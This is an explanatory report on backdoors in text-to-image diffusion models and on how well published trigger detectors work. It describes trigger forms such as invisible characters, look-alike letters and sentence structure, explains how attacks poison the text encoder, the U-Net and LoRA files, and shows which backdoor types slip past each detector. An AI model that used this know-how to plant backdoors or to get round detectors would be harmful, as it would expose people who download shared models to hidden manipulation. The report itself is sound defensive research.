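# Text-to-image backdoor detectors that assume a known backdoor type

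## How text-to-image backdoors work and what "type" means

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known openly released example, and many people run versions that someone else has modified and put online. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in such a model. The model works as expected until a prompt contains a signal chosen by the attacker (the trigger), and then it produces whatever the attacker wanted (the target). *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) presented the first such attack on a text-to-image diffusion model. Other attacks have followed, and so have detectors meant to catch prompts that contain a trigger. How far users can trust a detector depends a good deal on what they must know about the backdoor beforehand, and someone who got the model from a stranger usually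 knows nothing about it.

### From prompt to picture

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion as three modules. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into vectors of numbers. An image autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller grids of numbers and expands such grids back into pictures. A U-Net, a neural network that removes noise, sits between these two modules.

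During training, the developers compress a picture, add a known amount of random noise ε, and adjust the U-Net until its estimate of that noise is close. They minimise the average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖², where z_t is the noisy grid at step t, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's estimate. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each step, commonly over about 50 steps. The early steps mostly settle the layout and the later ones the detail. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them to make the picture follow the prompt more closely.

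The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Each region of the forming image has a query vector, and each token in the prompt has a key vector and a value vector. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attention weights as M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q is the queries, K is the keys and d is the vector length. The layer uses these weights to mix the values. A single token's weights, laid out over the picture, form its cross-attention map, which shows how strongly each region draws on that token. For the prompt "blonde man with glass near beach", the map for "beach" is strong where the beach is forming. The marker that closes the prompt also has a map, and its vector carries a kind of summary of the whole text. Wherever an attacker plants a backdoor, most of its effect on the picture has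 to pass through cross-attention, which is why several detectors compute their scores from these maps.

### A dog, a cat and an invisible character

One of Zhai and colleagues' BadT2I backdoors, when triggered, makes a model draw a cat instead of a dog. Its trigger is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen but that the text encoder still converts into a token. Given "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", the model draws a dog in an umbrella, but if a zero-width space precedes the prompt, it draws a cat in an umbrella. The target is the cat, and the model still follows the rest of the prompt.

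The swap works on the concept as well as the word. "Puppy" produced a kitten even though it never appeared in the training prompts. The trigger's cross-attention map was strongest over the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

The backdoor does not always work. In the dog-to-cat case, Zhai and colleagues found that 65.8% of triggered prompts produced the target (the attack success rate). On prompts without the trigger, the model's pictures were as good as before, so someone using it for ordinary work would have no reason to be suspicious. Its FID on those prompts, a standard measure of distance from real images where lower is better, was 12.75, compared with 12.97 for the untouched model.

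A backdoored model behaves only approximately normally without the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that poisoning the text encoder also distorts the meaning of prompts that contain no trigger, and that the distortion spreads through concepts close to the target. Standard evaluations can miss this because they mostly measure whether the trigger works and whether the pictures look good.

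### The four types

For detection, a backdoor's type is the kind of change it makes to the image. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, sorts backdoor targets into five types. Four of these cover the attacks researchers normally use to test detectors.

| Type | What the trigger changes | Example | Label in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
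| Whole image | Nearly the entire picture, whatever else the prompt asks for | "latte coffee" in the prompt brings up one fixed picture of a cat | ImageFix |
| Object | One object; the rest of the prompt stays in force | A dog becomes a cat | ObjectRep |
| Patch | A region of the picture, overlaid with a set image | A line-drawn smiling face in the upper left corner | ImagePatch |
| Style | The look of the picture | Everything comes out as a black and white photo | StyleAdd |

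The benchmark team proposed the fifth type, ObjectAdd, itself. A triggered prompt for a dog might produce three dogs, or a dog and a zebra. The other four types are the ones attackers in the literature have tried so far, and someone could still invent more.

Each type of backdoor affects the model's attention differently. In the BadT2I experiments, the trigger's attention map covered the corner patch for a patch backdoor, a cat's face for an object backdoor, and the entire picture for a style backdoor. There is no obvious reason a detector tuned to one of these patterns would respond to another.

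### Trigger form and place of injection

Backdoors also differ in the form of the trigger. It can be a single odd character, a word, a phrase, a whole sentence or a sentence structure. It can also look ordinary. Zhai and colleagues made "I love diffusion" work as a trigger, and its separate words did not activate the backdoor. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* defines the trigger as a region of meaning, so many differently worded prompts activate the same backdoor and there is no fixed string to search for.

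Backdoors also differ in where the attacker puts them. Some attacks alter only the text encoder, some the U-Net, and some arrive in a LoRA, a small file of weights that users load on top of an existing model. Attackers can also poison the training data. Most such attacks pair pictures with captions that don't match, which a careful curator might notice. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents an attack in which every poisoned caption fits its picture.

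The attacks that turn up in detector tests combine these features in different ways:

- Rickrolling, by Struppek and colleagues, alters the text encoder and typically uses a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. In its target prompt variant the attacker's description replaces the user's, so that a request for boats on a lake yields the singer Rick Astley. Its target attribute variant changes only some aspect of the picture, often the style.
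- VillanDiffusion produces a fixed picture when a chosen word appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues list it as a LoRA attack.
- BadT2I comes in patch, object and style versions. The patch version is the most dependable, with success rates up to 98.8% in the original experiments.
- EvilEdit swaps one object for another by editing the U-Net's cross-attention weights directly. It needs no training data, and Lin and colleagues timed it at under 17 seconds.
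- Personalization, or PaaS, comes from *Personalization as a Shortcut* (2023) and misuses the tools with which people teach a model a new subject from a handful of pictures. In a reproduction by *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), "beautiful car" gave a Chow Chow dog, while the misspelt "beautful car" gave a car.
- IBA, from *Trigger without Trace* (2025), makes the grammatical structure of a sentence the trigger and sits in the text encoder. "The child at table drew on big paper" can activate it where "The child drew on big paper at table" does not. It steers triggered prompts towards a single target prompt, which puts it closest to the whole-image type.
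- MasqLoRA hides in a LoRA that does what its label promises. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, built one that draws a car for "car" and a cat for "cool car", and report success rates up to 99.8%.
- STEBA, the attack half of *STEDiff*, is a faster way of planting a backdoor, up to 15.07 times quicker and with 82% less graphics memory. The name refers to the method of injection and not to a kind of picture.

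One attack can produce more than one type of backdoor. BadT2I uses the same invisible character as the trigger for three types, and Rickrolling uses the same look-alike letters for at least two. Different attacks can also produce the same type. EvilEdit and Personalization both swap objects, but EvilEdit edits weights by formula, while Personalization trains on a few pictures.

### One attack under two headings

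Researchers do not agree on where every attack belongs, and Rickrolling's target prompt variant is the clearest case. Struppek and colleagues define it as producing images that follow the attacker's description and ignore the original text, which makes it a whole-image backdoor. Lin and colleagues nevertheless put it under object replacement. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a detector of that name on the benchmark's attacks, does the same in its experiments but groups Rickrolling with the fixed-image attacks in its review of earlier work. The tests of NaviT2I, a detector based on changes in a model's internal activity, list the same variant under "entire image".

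The benchmark's measurements show how the confusion can arise. Lin and colleagues tested every attack in their object group on turning a dog into a cat. Rickrolling's target prompt variant did best, with GPT-4o, the language model they used as a judge, finding the cat in 96.8% of the pictures. They also measured how much of the rest of the prompt survived, by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about the other things the prompt mentioned. The figure was 5.5% for the Rickrolling variant, compared with 82.19% for BadT2I's object version and 85.25% for EvilEdit. Anyone who checked only for a cat would miss this difference and call the Rickrolling variant an excellent object backdoor.

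So the cat appears and almost everything else disappears. If an object backdoor leaves the rest of the prompt in force, this variant is better counted as a whole-image backdoor. It also fits the benchmark's ImageFix label imperfectly, because it fixes a description rather than a particular picture, and the results can vary between runs. That may explain its classification.

The boundary is also less sharp than the labels imply. The benchmark's two versions of Personalization preserved 30.34% and 60.22% of the remaining content, which puts them between the clear cases. Rickrolling's other variant, which the benchmark classifies as a style attack, can also add objects, according to the paper that introduced it. An average score "on object backdoors" is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks it includes, because a single whole-image attack can raise the average of a detector that is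 good only at detecting whole-image attacks.

### What someone with a downloaded model knows

The attacker has good reason to keep the type secret. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025), the NaviT2I paper, describes the usual threat, in which someone plants a backdoor in an open model and releases it as clean. Struppek and colleagues imagine an attacker spreading a poisoned text encoder through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. A tool that "improves" prompts could insert the trigger, so the victim would not have to type it deliberately. They also note that one encoder can hold several backdoors, in which case there is no single type.

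LoRA files make the problem worse because they are small and people share them casually. Lyu and colleagues report that popular ones on the sharing site Civitai reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, and that the main model-sharing communities generally have no dedicated backdoor audit for them. On ordinary prompts, a backdoored file behaves as its download page describes.

These are threat scenarios. Struppek et al. and Lyu et al. made the poisoned models in their papers themselves to show what is possible. Their work is good evidence that such attacks are effective and take few resources. It doesn't show how often anyone has released a poisoned model or which types users are most likely to meet, so it gives defenders little help in deciding which type to prepare for.

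### Four levels of defender knowledge

Claims that a detector works "without prior knowledge" can mean different things. This section distinguishes four situations, ordered from the most informed defender to the least.

Knowing the exact trigger can help a defender remove a backdoor, and knowing its position in the caption can help further. Zhai and colleagues further trained a model with a patch backdoor on ordinary captioned pictures, and the backdoor still worked after 10,000 steps. When they inserted the trigger at the start of some of the captions, where it had been when they planted the backdoor, the effect disappeared soon after the extra training began. When they inserted it at random positions, the effect faded only gradually.

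A defender who knows only the attack method is in a weaker position. Suppose they are confident that any backdoor in a model came from EvilEdit but don't know which phrase triggers it. They can still plant their own EvilEdit backdoors in a spare copy of the model, observe how it responds to triggered and clean prompts, and choose the measurement that best separates the two.

A weaker assumption is that the defender has only a list of possible types. Li, Xu and colleagues state this assumption openly for BlackMirror, where the defender knows the possible attack types but not whether a given prompt is an attack or, if so, which type it is. The list is still prior knowledge, and it helps only if it includes the backdoor's type.

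At the lowest level, the defender has only clean prompts. This best matches the position of someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SET, a detector designed for this case. SET learns the normal range of a model's internal responses from a small set of harmless prompts and flags anything that falls too far outside it.

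Testing a detector on a new trigger doesn't necessarily test it on a new backdoor type. If a research team tunes a detector on VillanDiffusion with one trigger word and tests it on VillanDiffusion with another, the trigger is new but the backdoor still replaces the whole image. The test can support a claim about new trigger words but not about object or style backdoors, even if the detector never uses the trigger itself.

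What a detector must know about the backdoor is also separate from the access it needs to the model. A white-box detector needs the model's weights and internal signals, while a black-box detector needs only prompts and the resulting images. BlackMirror is black-box but relies on a list of backdoor types. SET is white-box but calibrates on clean prompts alone.

### Reading the scores

The most relevant detectors here are input-level. They score each prompt and flag it as containing a trigger if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a test of 200 prompts, half of them with a trigger, gives the following results.

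| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triggered prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean prompts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, here 90 out of 110, or 81.8%. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector catches, here 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 85.7%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged, here 20%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. When a test set is half triggered and half clean, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so the baseline for accuracy is 50% rather than zero.

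The half-and-half split inflates precision. BlackMirror's tests use it, and it is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a real user would presumably meet triggers far less often. If the same detector checks 10,000 prompts, of which 10 contain a trigger, it catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1,998 clean ones. Precision falls from 81.8% to about 0.4%, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. For someone deciding whether to run a detector every day, the false-positive rate is often the number to look at first.

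All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, which some papers call AUC, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% means chance. A value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones, which happens when a backdoor shifts the measured signal in the opposite direction from what the detector's designers expected.

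A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. If every triggered prompt scores above every clean one, AUROC is 100%, but a threshold above all the scores still flags nothing, so recall is zero. A user who has no triggered prompts from the model being tested cannot choose the threshold by measuring recall at different values.

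## Check whether the warning sign fits only one type of backdoor

An input-level detector measures something its designers expect a trigger to change, such as how closely the attention maps resemble one another. The choice of this warning sign can introduce an unstated assumption about the backdoor type. For example, a research team can truthfully say that its defender knows nothing about the backdoor and still have picked a sign that only whole-image backdoors produce.

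A reader can check this by finding the passage that explains why a trigger should cause the warning sign and asking whether the explanation holds for each of the four types. If the measurement would change for only one of them, the detector suits only that type, even if its description sounds general.

### T2IShield: attention maps that become alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented *T2IShield*, which they believed to be the first method for detecting triggered prompts in text-to-image diffusion models. Later detectors have surpassed it, but it is still the clearest example of a warning sign that fits only one type of backdoor.

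T2IShield is a white-box detector. Wang and colleagues averaged each token's cross-attention map over the 50 denoising steps and compared clean prompts with triggered ones. In one example, each word in the clean prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach" had a distinct map. When the prompt contained the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte" or a Rickrolling look-alike letter, the maps of all the words had much the same structure. Wang and colleagues named this the assimilation phenomenon.

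Their explanation is that, to generate specific content, "the trigger must suppress the representation of other tokens". This assumes that the backdoor replaces the whole image. Suppression makes sense in that case, because the other words describe things that the target picture doesn't contain. But the explanation doesn't hold for BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor. With the prompt about a dog in an umbrella, the attacker wants to keep the umbrella, so the trigger doesn't need to suppress that word.

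The simpler of T2IShield's two tests, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), puts a number on how alike the maps are:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ √( Σₓ Σᵧ (M⁽ⁱ⁾ₓᵧ − M̄ₓᵧ)² )

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the averaged map of token i, M̄ is the mean of all the maps, and x and y run over the cells of the grid. The square root is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the ordinary distance between two grids. F is therefore the average distance of a map from the mean map, and it is small if the trigger has made all the maps alike. FTT flags a prompt when F is below 2.5.

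A toy example with invented numbers shows what happens with different types of backdoor. Suppose the picture has only four cells and the prompt has two words that matter, "dog" and "beach". The example leaves out the trigger's own map to keep the arithmetic short.

| Prompt | Map of "dog" | Map of "beach" | F |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Clean | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.83 |
| Whole-image backdoor, triggered | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 0.71 |
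| Object backdoor, triggered | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.83 |

For the clean prompt, the mean map is 2, 0, 0, 2. Each word's map differs from it by 2 in two cells, so its distance is √(4 + 4) = 2.83. Under the whole-image backdoor, each map differs from the mean by 0.5 in two cells, and the distance falls to √0.5 = 0.71. Any threshold between the two values separates the clean prompt from the backdoored one. The object backdoor draws a cat where the dog would have been and leaves the beach unchanged, so F is the same as for the clean prompt and no threshold can separate the two.

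Real maps would not match so exactly, and the trigger's own map would shift F a little. But the BadT2I maps described earlier suggest that patch and style backdoors would also be hard to detect, because both can work while the remaining words' maps stay in their usual places.

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, both of which replaced the whole image. The paper's headline F1 score of 88.9% is the average over these two attacks for the second test, CDA, a classifier trained on the structure of the maps. FTT averaged 86.5%, with 95.0% on Rickrolling and 78.0% on VillanDiffusion. None of these scores measures how well T2IShield detects object, patch or style backdoors.

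The warning sign was clearer for some whole-image backdoors than for others. Rickrolling's triggers made the maps alike in both structure and strength, but VillanDiffusion's left the strength varying from word to word, so its triggered prompts looked more like clean ones. On VillanDiffusion, FTT had 66.1% precision and 95.8% recall. If half the prompts in that test were clean, FTT wrongly flagged about 49% of the clean ones, compared with about 8% for Rickrolling at the same threshold. Clean prompts contain no trigger, so much of that difference may come from the models themselves. Wang and colleagues had further trained the VillanDiffusion models on pictures of faces.

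One advantage of FTT is its speed. Wang and colleagues found that it adds about 0.009 seconds per prompt to the roughly 14 seconds needed to generate the picture.

### UFID: pictures that stay alike

Guan, Hu and colleagues, in *UFID*, proposed a black-box detector. They reasoned that a trigger outweighs the rest of the prompt, so changing the rest should make little difference to a triggered picture and a large difference to a clean one. UFID works as follows:

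1. Append a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to the prompt. Repeat with other phrases to get several variants, four by default.
2. Generate a picture from the original prompt and from each variant.
3. Convert each picture into a vector with an image encoder, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
4. Treat the pictures as the nodes of a graph and the similarities as the weights of the lines between them. Calculate the graph's density.
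5. Flag the prompt if the density is above a threshold.

The density is DS = Σ S(yₘ, yₙ) / (|M|(|M| − 1)), where S is the similarity of two pictures, the sum runs over all pairs, and |M| is the number of variants. The denominator is the same for every prompt, so DS is proportional to the average similarity.

Detection depends a good deal on the encoder. In the extended version, *UFID* (2024), the AUROC on VillanDiffusion was 0.94 with the default encoder, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. It was 0.64 with a comparable encoder trained on ImageNet pictures.

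Guan and colleagues set UFID's threshold without triggered prompts. They generate pictures from 20 clean prompts, calculate each picture's average similarity to the others, and use the highest average as the threshold. Checking only this calibration would miss UFID's assumption about the type of backdoor, which is in the warning sign. The detector responds only if triggered pictures resemble one another more than clean pictures do.

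The assumption that triggered pictures are less varied than clean ones also appears in the mathematics. Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem about diffusion models that start from noise, without a text prompt. They model clean and triggered pictures as two bell-shaped distributions with spreads σ_c and σ_b, and prove that after a small disturbance the clean pictures are still more varied than the triggered ones by a definite margin. But the theorem requires σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ², where ρ² is 2, so it assumes that clean pictures are much more varied to begin with. Even if the proof is sound, it can't show that the sign is general, because it doesn't cover backdoors whose pictures are as varied as clean ones.

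Guan and colleagues call it "a practical assumption" that triggered pictures resemble one another more than clean ones do. They acknowledge that UFID will perform worse when triggered pictures are as diverse as clean ones, as with BadT2I.

The UFID paper also tests an attacker who knows about UFID and mixes clean pictures into the set of targets. UFID became less accurate as the share of clean pictures rose, but the backdoor soon stopped producing anything like its target, which the paper counts as evidence of resilience. However, the attack in that test aimed to produce a single picture of Mickey Mouse, so adding variety necessarily undermined it. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats can produce varied pictures and still do what the attacker wants.

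### Why a gap of 0.0085 is useless

In the BlackMirror paper, Li and colleagues measured the average similarity that UFID relies on. The figures below are theirs, and the backdoor types follow this report's definitions.

| Attack | Type | Triggered | Clean | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 0.9446 | 0.8167 | 0.1279 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 0.9308 | 0.7989 | 0.1319 |
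| BadT2I, dog to cat | Object | 0.7569 | 0.7484 | 0.0085 |
| BadT2I, patch | Patch | 0.7667 | 0.7484 | 0.0183 |
| BadT2I, black and white | Style | 0.7643 | 0.7484 | 0.0159 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | Style | 0.8063 | 0.7989 | 0.0074 |

Triggered pictures were more alike than clean ones in every row, as expected. But the gap for the object backdoor was about a fifteenth of the gap for VillanDiffusion.

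A small gap between two averages can still be useful if the scores vary little within each group. Here they do vary, because some clean prompts naturally lead to more uniform pictures than others, and Li and colleagues describe the two groups as poorly separated. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value invented for illustration. The VillanDiffusion gap would then give an AUROC of about 96%, and the dog-to-cat gap about 55%, barely better than guessing.

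A threshold that works for one model can also fail on another. Average similarity for clean prompts ranged from 0.7484 on the BadT2I models to 0.8167 on the VillanDiffusion model, a difference of 0.0683, or eight times the dog-to-cat gap. A threshold low enough to catch the average triggered prompt on BadT2I, at 0.7569, would also flag the average clean prompt on both of the other models. Someone checking a downloaded model can set the threshold by measuring clean prompts on that model, but its clean and triggered prompts would still overlap in similarity.

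Guan and colleagues had reported better results on some backdoors that don't fix the whole image. Their AUROC was 0.87 on the black-and-white version of Rickrolling, and 0.82 and 0.81 on Personalization with two different datasets. These scores are lower than the 0.96 and 0.94 for VillanDiffusion but well above chance.

The trigger in the Personalization attack produced pictures of one particular cat toy, so the images shared a distinctive subject even when the background changed, which helps explain the attack's score. An object backdoor that produces any cat, in any pose, gives UFID less similarity to detect. The style result is harder to reconcile with BlackMirror's gap of 0.0074. Guan and colleagues used collections of Pokémon pictures and faces, while Li and colleagues used prompts written like everyday photo captions, which may partly explain the difference.

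### Adding a second sign

The extended version of *UFID* tries to fix the BadT2I problem. With a backdoor that draws a bicycle for "motorbike", the density scores of clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart. The paper therefore adds a measure of how badly the picture fits the prompt, also calculated with CLIP. The fit should be worse if the prompt mentions a motorbike and the picture shows a bicycle. The final score is the sum of this mismatch and a rescaled density.

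On 100 ChatGPT-written prompts for each type of BadT2I backdoor, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for objects and 0.86 for styles. This fix is sensible and stays black-box, but it replaces one assumption with two, since the detector now responds when pictures are unusually alike or fit the prompt unusually badly.

Li and colleagues' measurements in BlackMirror cast some doubt on the second sign. The average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell from 0.3206 for clean prompts to 0.3046 for BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, but only to 0.3203 for the patch backdoor. A small patch changes little of what the picture shows, so a measure of overall fit is unlikely to detect it. It isn't clear how the combined score reached 0.90 on patches, so that result is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

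### GrainPS: what the trigger does to the nouns

In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues argued that T2IShield and UFID share a flaw because both rely on a strong bond between the trigger and a specific target image. In a whole-image backdoor, the trigger dominates the rest of the prompt, so the attention maps become alike and adding random phrases to the prompt has little effect. In an object backdoor, the other words still shape the image. Xu and colleagues looked at attention maps for EvilEdit and Personalization and found that they did not become alike. The maps resembled those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger's words now corresponded to the target object. In their EvilEdit example, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra, but the zebra was still walking among people, as described in the prompt.

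In their tests, F1 on EvilEdit was 5.90% for UFID and 36.02% for T2IShield. Both detectors did much better on the whole-image attacks.

T2IShield makes the same assumption when it locates the trigger in a flagged prompt, a step that doesn't use attention maps. It cuts the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture still resembles the original. It repeats this until one token is left. This method depends on the trigger producing the same picture without the rest of the prompt. In tests by Xu and colleagues, its F1 score for locating triggers was 91.05% on VillanDiffusion, 9.40% on Personalization and zero on EvilEdit.

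Their own detector, GrainPS, makes the weaker assumption that a trigger may affect only some of the object words in a prompt. It uses the key and value vectors that the model computes from the text for cross-attention. In a clean model, the vectors for "beautiful cat" are close to those for "cat", because a beautiful cat is still a cat, but they are far apart in a model backdoored to draw a zebra for "beautiful cat". GrainPS looks for this gap, which Xu and colleagues call semantics misalignment, in the following steps.

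GrainPS uses a part-of-speech tagger to find the object words in the prompt, then pairs every word with every object word. A prompt with N words, of which K are object words, gives N × K pairs, such as "beautiful cat" and "street cat".

The model's text encoder converts the pair and the object word alone into vectors. GrainPS multiplies both by the key and value weight matrices in each cross-attention layer, calculates the cosine similarity of the results, and averages it over the layers. A low average means the added word has changed how the model represents the object word.

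**Correct for ordinary meaning.** Some innocent words also change a noun a great deal. A motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general. GrainPS therefore asks how similar the two phrases are according to BERT, a separate language model that the attacker hasn't touched, and subtracts that figure:

SA = similarity in the image model − similarity in BERT

In a made-up example, "motorcycle store" and "store" have a similarity of 0.50 in the image model and 0.60 in BERT. The score is −0.10, so the two models roughly agree. If "beautiful cat" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.45 in the image model and 0.90 in BERT, the score is −0.45, which suggests something is wrong with the image model.

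To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 clean captions from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and scored every pair of captions in an ordinary pre-trained model. They averaged the lowest 5% of the scores and used the result, about −0.29, as the threshold for every attack. The number of captions made little difference. The threshold was −0.291 with 10 captions and −0.276 with 10,000.

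GrainPS counts each pair below the threshold once against the added word, or twice if the two words are next to each other in the prompt. It then compares each word's total with a limit of 2 to decide whether to flag the prompt, and identifies the word responsible as the likely trigger.

GrainPS calculates all of this from the text encoder and the cross-attention weights, so it is white-box. It doesn't need an image or an attention map.

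### How well GrainPS did

Xu and colleagues planted six backdoors with each of four attacks, using different triggers and targets, and tested every model on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. Because half the prompts were clean, the false-positive rates below can be calculated from the precision and recall.

| Attack | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
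| Rickrolling | Whole image | 99.07% | 94.50% | 96.73% | 0.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 94.20% | 92.00% | 93.09% | 5.7% |
| Personalization | Object | 91.03% | 86.89% | 88.40% | 8.6% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 83.99% | 90.61% | 86.93% | 17.3% |

This is strong evidence that the new warning sign works for two types of backdoor, while the older signs worked for only one. It is also better evidence than T2IShield's, because a single threshold, set on clean captions, worked across all 24 models.

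The results are still weaker on object backdoors. Xu and colleagues say that precision and recall exceed 90% in all scenarios, but on the two object attacks only one of the two measures is above 90%. On EvilEdit, GrainPS wrongly flagged about one clean prompt in six, which would make it hard to use daily. EvilEdit's changes to the cross-attention weights may also affect how the model handles some ordinary words.

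Xu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the BERT correction, the F1 score fell by 4.19 points on EvilEdit and 2.09 on Personalization, but hardly changed on the whole-image attacks. Replacing the counting rule with one that flags a prompt as soon as any single pair looks suspicious lowered the score by 9.91 points on EvilEdit. So the counting rule seems to contribute more than the BERT correction, at least for object backdoors.

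### What GrainPS assumes in turn

GrainPS can detect a backdoor only if the trigger changes how the model interprets an object word, so it can miss patch and style backdoors. When the prompt asks for a dog, a model with a patch backdoor still generates a dog but adds a picture in the corner, and one with a style backdoor generates the dog in black and white.

GrainPS may still catch some of these backdoors. It compares the vectors for the whole pair, so a trigger that makes the text encoder add "black and white photo" to the meaning could lower the score even though the noun is intact. Rickrolling's style variant works roughly like this. GrainPS seems less likely to catch BadT2I, whose poisoned training data could change parts of the U-Net that GrainPS doesn't examine. GrainPS also wouldn't test BadT2I's invisible character separately unless the part-of-speech tagger treated it as a word.

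The published results don't settle the matter. In the BlackMirror paper, Li and colleagues compare several detectors on eight backdoors but leave the GrainPS entries blank for Rickrolling's style variant and all three BadT2I backdoors, including the object one. The entries they filled in are almost identical to those Xu and colleagues published earlier, so they probably copied them instead of running GrainPS again. The blanks are best read as missing tests, not failures. Because of these blanks, GrainPS's average F1 in that comparison, 91.29%, covers only whole-image and object backdoors, while the averages beside it cover all four types.

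GrainPS also assumes that the trigger still works when the prompt is split into word pairs, while T2IShield's maps and UFID's pictures don't depend on the trigger's form in the same way. "Beautiful cat" still works because GrainPS puts those two words together, but "I love diffusion" probably doesn't, because that backdoor needs the whole three-word phrase. IBA uses sentence structure as the trigger, which is lost when GrainPS splits the sentence.

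More recent attacks make this a practical concern. Li and colleagues, who designed SET, report that existing input-level defences become much less effective when the trigger is implicit rather than a visible word. A user who picks GrainPS because it handles object backdoors should therefore also check which triggers it can find. GrainPS flags trigger words, so it has no word to flag when an object backdoor is triggered by the structure of a sentence.

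## Check whether the detector was tuned on the attacks it is tested on

Even if a detector looks for a warning sign that every type of backdoor produces, it needs a threshold and often other settings, such as which denoising steps to measure. If researchers fit these settings to triggered prompts, the detector depends on the attacks that supplied those prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger has no triggered prompts for it, so they can't refit the settings.

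Papers usually disclose this kind of tuning, though often under "implementation details" rather than where they describe the defender. A reader can list every value the researchers chose and note which data they used to choose it. If the results table includes the attacks that supplied this data, the scores measure how well the detector works on attacks its designers already had.

In the T2IShield paper, Wang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor, but they tuned the detector's settings on two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. Even for FTT, the simple test of how alike the attention maps are, they based the threshold on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. They settled on 2.5, which gave the best average F1 score on the two attacks.

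### CDA: a classifier trained on two attacks

T2IShield's other test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), depends more heavily on triggered examples. It starts from the same averaged attention maps as FTT but looks at how they vary as well as how much. CDA works as follows:

1. Flatten each token's map into a row of numbers, and use principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to reduce the row to 20 numbers.
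2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these rows, C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ, where L is the number of tokens, Sᵢ is the compressed map of token i and S̄ is the mean.
3. Take the matrix logarithm of C, which lets an ordinary linear classifier handle it.
4. Apply linear discriminant analysis, which projects the result onto a line and classifies the prompt by where it falls.

The covariance matrix has the same size for prompts of any length, and it records which of the 20 numbers rise and fall together from one token to the next. This probably explains why CDA does better than FTT on VillanDiffusion, whose triggers give the maps a common structure but uneven strength. FTT counts differences in strength as distance, so the maps look varied. In a covariance matrix, maps that are stronger and weaker copies of one pattern vary in only one direction.

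Setting the line in the last step requires labelled examples. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered prompts from eight Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion backdoors. They then tested it on eight other backdoors, which had new triggers and targets but were made with the same two attacks. CDA's average F1 score was 90.8% on Rickrolling and 86.9% on VillanDiffusion.

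In an appendix to the T2IShield paper, Wang and colleagues tuned each detector on one of two attacks and tested it on both, to see how well it detected an attack it wasn't tuned on. For FTT, tuning means choosing the threshold.

| Detector | Tuned on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CDA | Rickrolling | Rickrolling | 96.1% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling | 98.9% | 67.6% | 79.7% |
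| CDA | VillanDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | 74.9% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | 75.9% | 83.8% | 79.0% |
| FTT | Rickrolling | Rickrolling | 99.7% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling | 91.4% | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | 63.3% | 98.2% | 76.9% |
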